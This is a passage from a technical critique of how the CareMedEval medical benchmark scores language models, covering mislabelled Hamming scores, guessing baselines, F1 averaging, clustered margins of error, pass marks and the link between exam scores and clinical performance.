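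The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. MedGemma scores higher than Gemma 3 on exact match (0.28 to 0.27), but Gemma 3 scores higher on F1 (0.75 to 0.73) and on the exam score (0.51 to 0.50). These gaps are too small to matter, but if a paper reported only one score, one model would still appear better.

### A Hamming score that does not fit its definition

Bonzi and colleagues define the Hamming score as above, but their published figures do not match that definition. They report 0.11 for a program that always chooses option A. On average, 2.6 of the five options are correct and 2.4 are wrong. Even if A were never correct, the program would rightly leave out an average of 1.4 wrong options per question, for a score of 1.4/5, or 0.28. Every question on which A is correct would raise the score.

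Always answering A alone can give an average intersection over union as low as 0.11. This would happen if A were correct on a third of the questions and the answer keys to those questions had three options each (1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11).

This program's other results also look odd. Its exam score is 0.00, though it should earn 0.5 whenever the key is A and one other option. Its exact match ratio is also 0.00, though A would be the key for about 20 of the questions with one correct option if the letters were evenly spread. The figure for random guessing is therefore better evidence. A program that chooses one to three options at random should get a Hamming score of about 0.50 and an intersection over union of about 0.30, and the reported figure is 0.29.

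The cause may be a confusing name. The Stack Overflow thread *getting the accuracy for multi label prediction in scikit learn* includes a function called "hamming_score" that computes intersection over union. Bonzi and colleagues have released their code, so anyone can check which formula it uses. If the formula is wrong, they can get the score as defined by subtracting the share of wrong judgements, which scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.hamming_loss* computes, from 1.

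GPT-4.1's reported score of 0.78 is not yet safe to compare with Hamming scores from other benchmarks. The model's true Hamming score is probably higher because intersection over union, unlike the Hamming score, gives no credit for leaving out wrong options.

### What guessing earns

Guessing at random among the 31 possible answers to each question would match about 17 of CareMedEval's 534 answer keys, an exact match ratio of 0.03.

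Scores with partial credit have a much higher baseline. Always choosing the three most common letters in CareMedEval's keys gives an exact match ratio of 0.03, an exam score of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.55. The choice of letters hardly matters, because keys contain about half of the options and any three letters would give an F1 of about 0.53 on average.

II-Medical-8B, a small medical model, has an F1 of 0.51, which is below this baseline. Its exact match ratio is 0.13, well above the 0.03 for guessing. A reader who saw only the F1 might think the model got half marks.

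One way to make the scores easier to compare is to rescale them so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With the three-letter program as the baseline, GPT-4.1's F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.64, its exam score from 0.68 to 0.60, and its exact match ratio from 0.49 to 0.47. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three results shrinks from 0.35 to 0.17.

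F1 also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a model answers B and C when the key is B, C and E, then answers B when the key is A. Its F1 scores are 0.8 and 0, which average 0.40. Pooling the two questions before calculating precision (2/3) and recall (2/4) gives an F1 of 0.57 for the same answers.

### The margin of error

CareMedEval's 534 questions are a sample of all the questions that examiners could have written about papers like these. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If the questions are independent of one another, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

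SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.49 × 0.51 / 534) = 0.0216

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 4.2 points. GPT-4.1's exact match ratio of 49% would then have a confidence interval of about 45% to 53%.

But the questions are not independent. They concern only 37 articles, with 14.4 questions per article on average. A model that misunderstands how a trial worked may miss several questions about it, so 14 questions on one article contain less information than 14 questions on different articles. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

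D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of questions per article, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two questions about the same article. If r is 0, getting one question right has no bearing on the next. If r is 1, the model gets either all of an article's questions right or all of them wrong. With r = 0.1,

D = 1 + 13.4 × 0.1 = 2.34

The design effect multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The margin therefore grows by a factor of √2.34, or 1.53, from 4.2 to 6.5 points. The test is only as precise as one with 228 independent questions (534/2.34).

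The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and the margin depends on it quite strongly:

| Correlation within an article | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 534 | 4.2 points |
| 0.05 | 1.67 | 320 | 5.5 points |
| 0.1 | 2.34 | 228 | 6.5 points |
| 0.2 | 3.68 | 145 | 8.1 points |

Anyone with a model's question-by-question results can avoid the assumption by *bootstrapping* over articles. A program draws 37 articles at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the score on all the questions about them. It does this 10,000 times, and the range of the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% interval. This also accounts for some articles having 8 questions and others 16.

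Because of clustering, adding new articles to a dataset reduces the margin more than adding questions about the same articles. If r is 0.1, writing twice as many questions about the same 37 articles would reduce the margin from 6.5 to 5.8 points, while adding another 37 articles with the usual number of questions each would reduce it to 4.6.

Stand-alone questions have less of this problem. A score of 95% on MedQA's 1,273 US test questions has a margin of error of about 1.2 points under the simple formula. Margins of this kind don't account for errors in the answer key, which adding more questions would not correct.

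### Comparing two models

Two models take the same test, so the best comparison looks at the questions on which exactly one of them was right. Bonzi and colleagues do this with *McNemar's test*. If one model alone was right on b questions and the other alone on c, the test asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z-score above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Qwen3-8B's lead of six points over II-Medical-8B, or about 32 questions, was significant by this standard.

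This version of the test also assumes that questions are independent. Suppose exactly one of the two models was right on 134 questions, a quarter of the test. Then a six-point lead (32 questions) gives a z of 32/√134, or 2.8. A design effect of 2.34 reduces z to 1.8, which is not significant. The correlation between questions on the same article might well be lower for differences between models than for scores, because a hard article is hard for both. Still, with only 37 articles, a six-point lead is weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were independent.

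Reasoning adds another source of variation. The models answered directly under a setting that always picks the most likely next word, so a second run should give nearly the same result. For the comparison of reasoning settings, Bonzi and colleagues generated one reasoning trace per question with each model's default settings, and a second run could have produced different reasoning and answers. They do not report how much the scores vary between runs, which matters for a gap as small as the one between GPT-OSS-120B (0.54) and GPT-4.1 (0.53).

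### Pass marks

GPT-4.1's exam score rises from 0.68 without reasoning to 0.71 with it. GPT-OSS-120B also reaches 0.71, so both models are just above the minimum of 14 out of 20 (0.70) that Bonzi and colleagues use for comparison.

This does not mean that they passed the article exam, because 14 out of 20 is not its pass mark. In their guide for candidates in *Mémento du candidat*, Vicente and Etienne (2025) explain that the minimum applies to "rank A" knowledge, the part of the syllabus that every doctor must know. Most of CareMedEval's questions are multiple-response, and according to Université de Lille's *Cadrage des éléments de la R2C* (2023), such questions never count towards the minimum, even when they test rank A knowledge. Students first sat exams with this threshold in October 2023, and CareMedEval's official questions come from the national ranking exams that preceded them.

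Even if 0.70 were the right threshold, a score of 0.71 would not reliably show that a model had reached it, because the margin of error on the exam score is about three points if the questions are independent and more than four with a design effect of 2.34. The marking rule could also change the result. Given their exact match ratios, these two models can have made exactly two mismatches on at most about 24% of the questions. Giving those answers 0.2 instead of 0.25 would lower the models' scores by up to 1.2 points, which could put both just below 0.70.

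Unlike the students, the models also had to answer without figures or tables, which probably lowered their scores. The lenient marking probably raised them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Students' marks on the same questions would be a much better comparison than a threshold, but they are not public. According to ministry figures quoted by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, nearly 90% of students reached the minimum in October 2023. This overall pass rate does not show how well students read articles.

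The US pass mark is now too low to separate models. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on MedQA scored above 60%, and the lowest score was 67.5%. The models included MedGemma 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

### Do exam scores predict clinical performance?

A pass mark compares a model with students on an exam. Hospitals need to know whether a model with a higher exam score will also do better at clinical work. The largest attempt to answer this is a meta-analysis in *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025). It compared 702 results for 85 models, taken from 168 studies of medical tasks, with the models' scores on the usual benchmarks.

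The *Spearman correlation* measures how closely a benchmark's ranking of models matches their ranking on a clinical task. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. MedQA had the highest correlation of any benchmark, at 0.59. Benchmark scores are therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which model will do better on clinical tasks.

The correlation varied a lot between tasks:

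| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management of a patient | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA scores best predict performance on tasks that resemble MedQA questions. They poorly predict how well a model finds information in a document, the task closest to reading a research article. The analysis did not include CareMedEval, so we don't know whether an article-based exam would be a better predictor.

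Kim and Yoon describe these results as real-world clinical performance, but 66% of them came from multiple-choice questions. The correlation with MedQA was 0.76 for studies that used specialist board exams and 0.54 for those that used written patient cases, so part of the overall correlation is between one exam and another. The exam format cannot explain all of it, though, since the correlation was still 0.55 on tasks where people rated the models' answers.

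The correlation may also have little to do with medicine. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance at 0.54, about the same as MedMCQA. HumanEval, a programming test, correlated at 0.52. The simplest explanation is that stronger models do better at almost everything.

The data are also limited. Studies compared only 3.6 models per task on average, and with three models a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The overall figure averages many such crude values. Also, 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores.

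Their literature search ended in January 2025, before many studies of reasoning models had appeared. The models they covered ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which makes two tests more likely to rank them in the same order. Today's leading models score within a few points of each other on MedQA, so their ranking on it is probably a much worse guide to their clinical performance than 0.59 suggests.

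### What the documentation should state

Most of these problems would be easy to avoid if people who publish datasets documented the scoring in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The formula for each score, with a worked example | A reader can spot a mislabelled score |
| Whether F1 is an average over questions or a pooled figure | The same answers can score 0.40 or 0.57 |
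| The marks for blank or unreadable answers | A formatting fault can look like ignorance |
| Which questions announce a single answer, and any essential or unacceptable options | A program needs these to apply the exam's own rules |
| Scores for random guessing and for the best fixed answer | An F1 of 0.51 can be worse than guessing |
| The number of articles, and which questions belong to each | Others can calculate a margin that allows for clustering |
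| The number of runs and the model settings | Readers can judge whether a small gap would survive a second run |
| What the models did not receive, such as figures | Some errors may come from missing material |
| The source of any pass mark, and the questions it covers | A threshold for one exam may not apply to another |

The maintainers should also publish every model's answer to every question, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did. Other researchers could then recalculate the scores without rerunning the models if the answer key or the scoring formula is corrected.

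A published result can include most of this in a sentence or two. For example, a report could say, "GPT-4.1 without reasoning scored 0.49 on exact match (95% interval 0.43 to 0.55, allowing for clustering of questions within 37 articles), compared with 0.03 for random guessing. The result comes from one run using only article text, with no figures or tables." This interval assumes a within-article correlation of 0.1, and the maintainers could replace it with an interval calculated from the model's actual answers.
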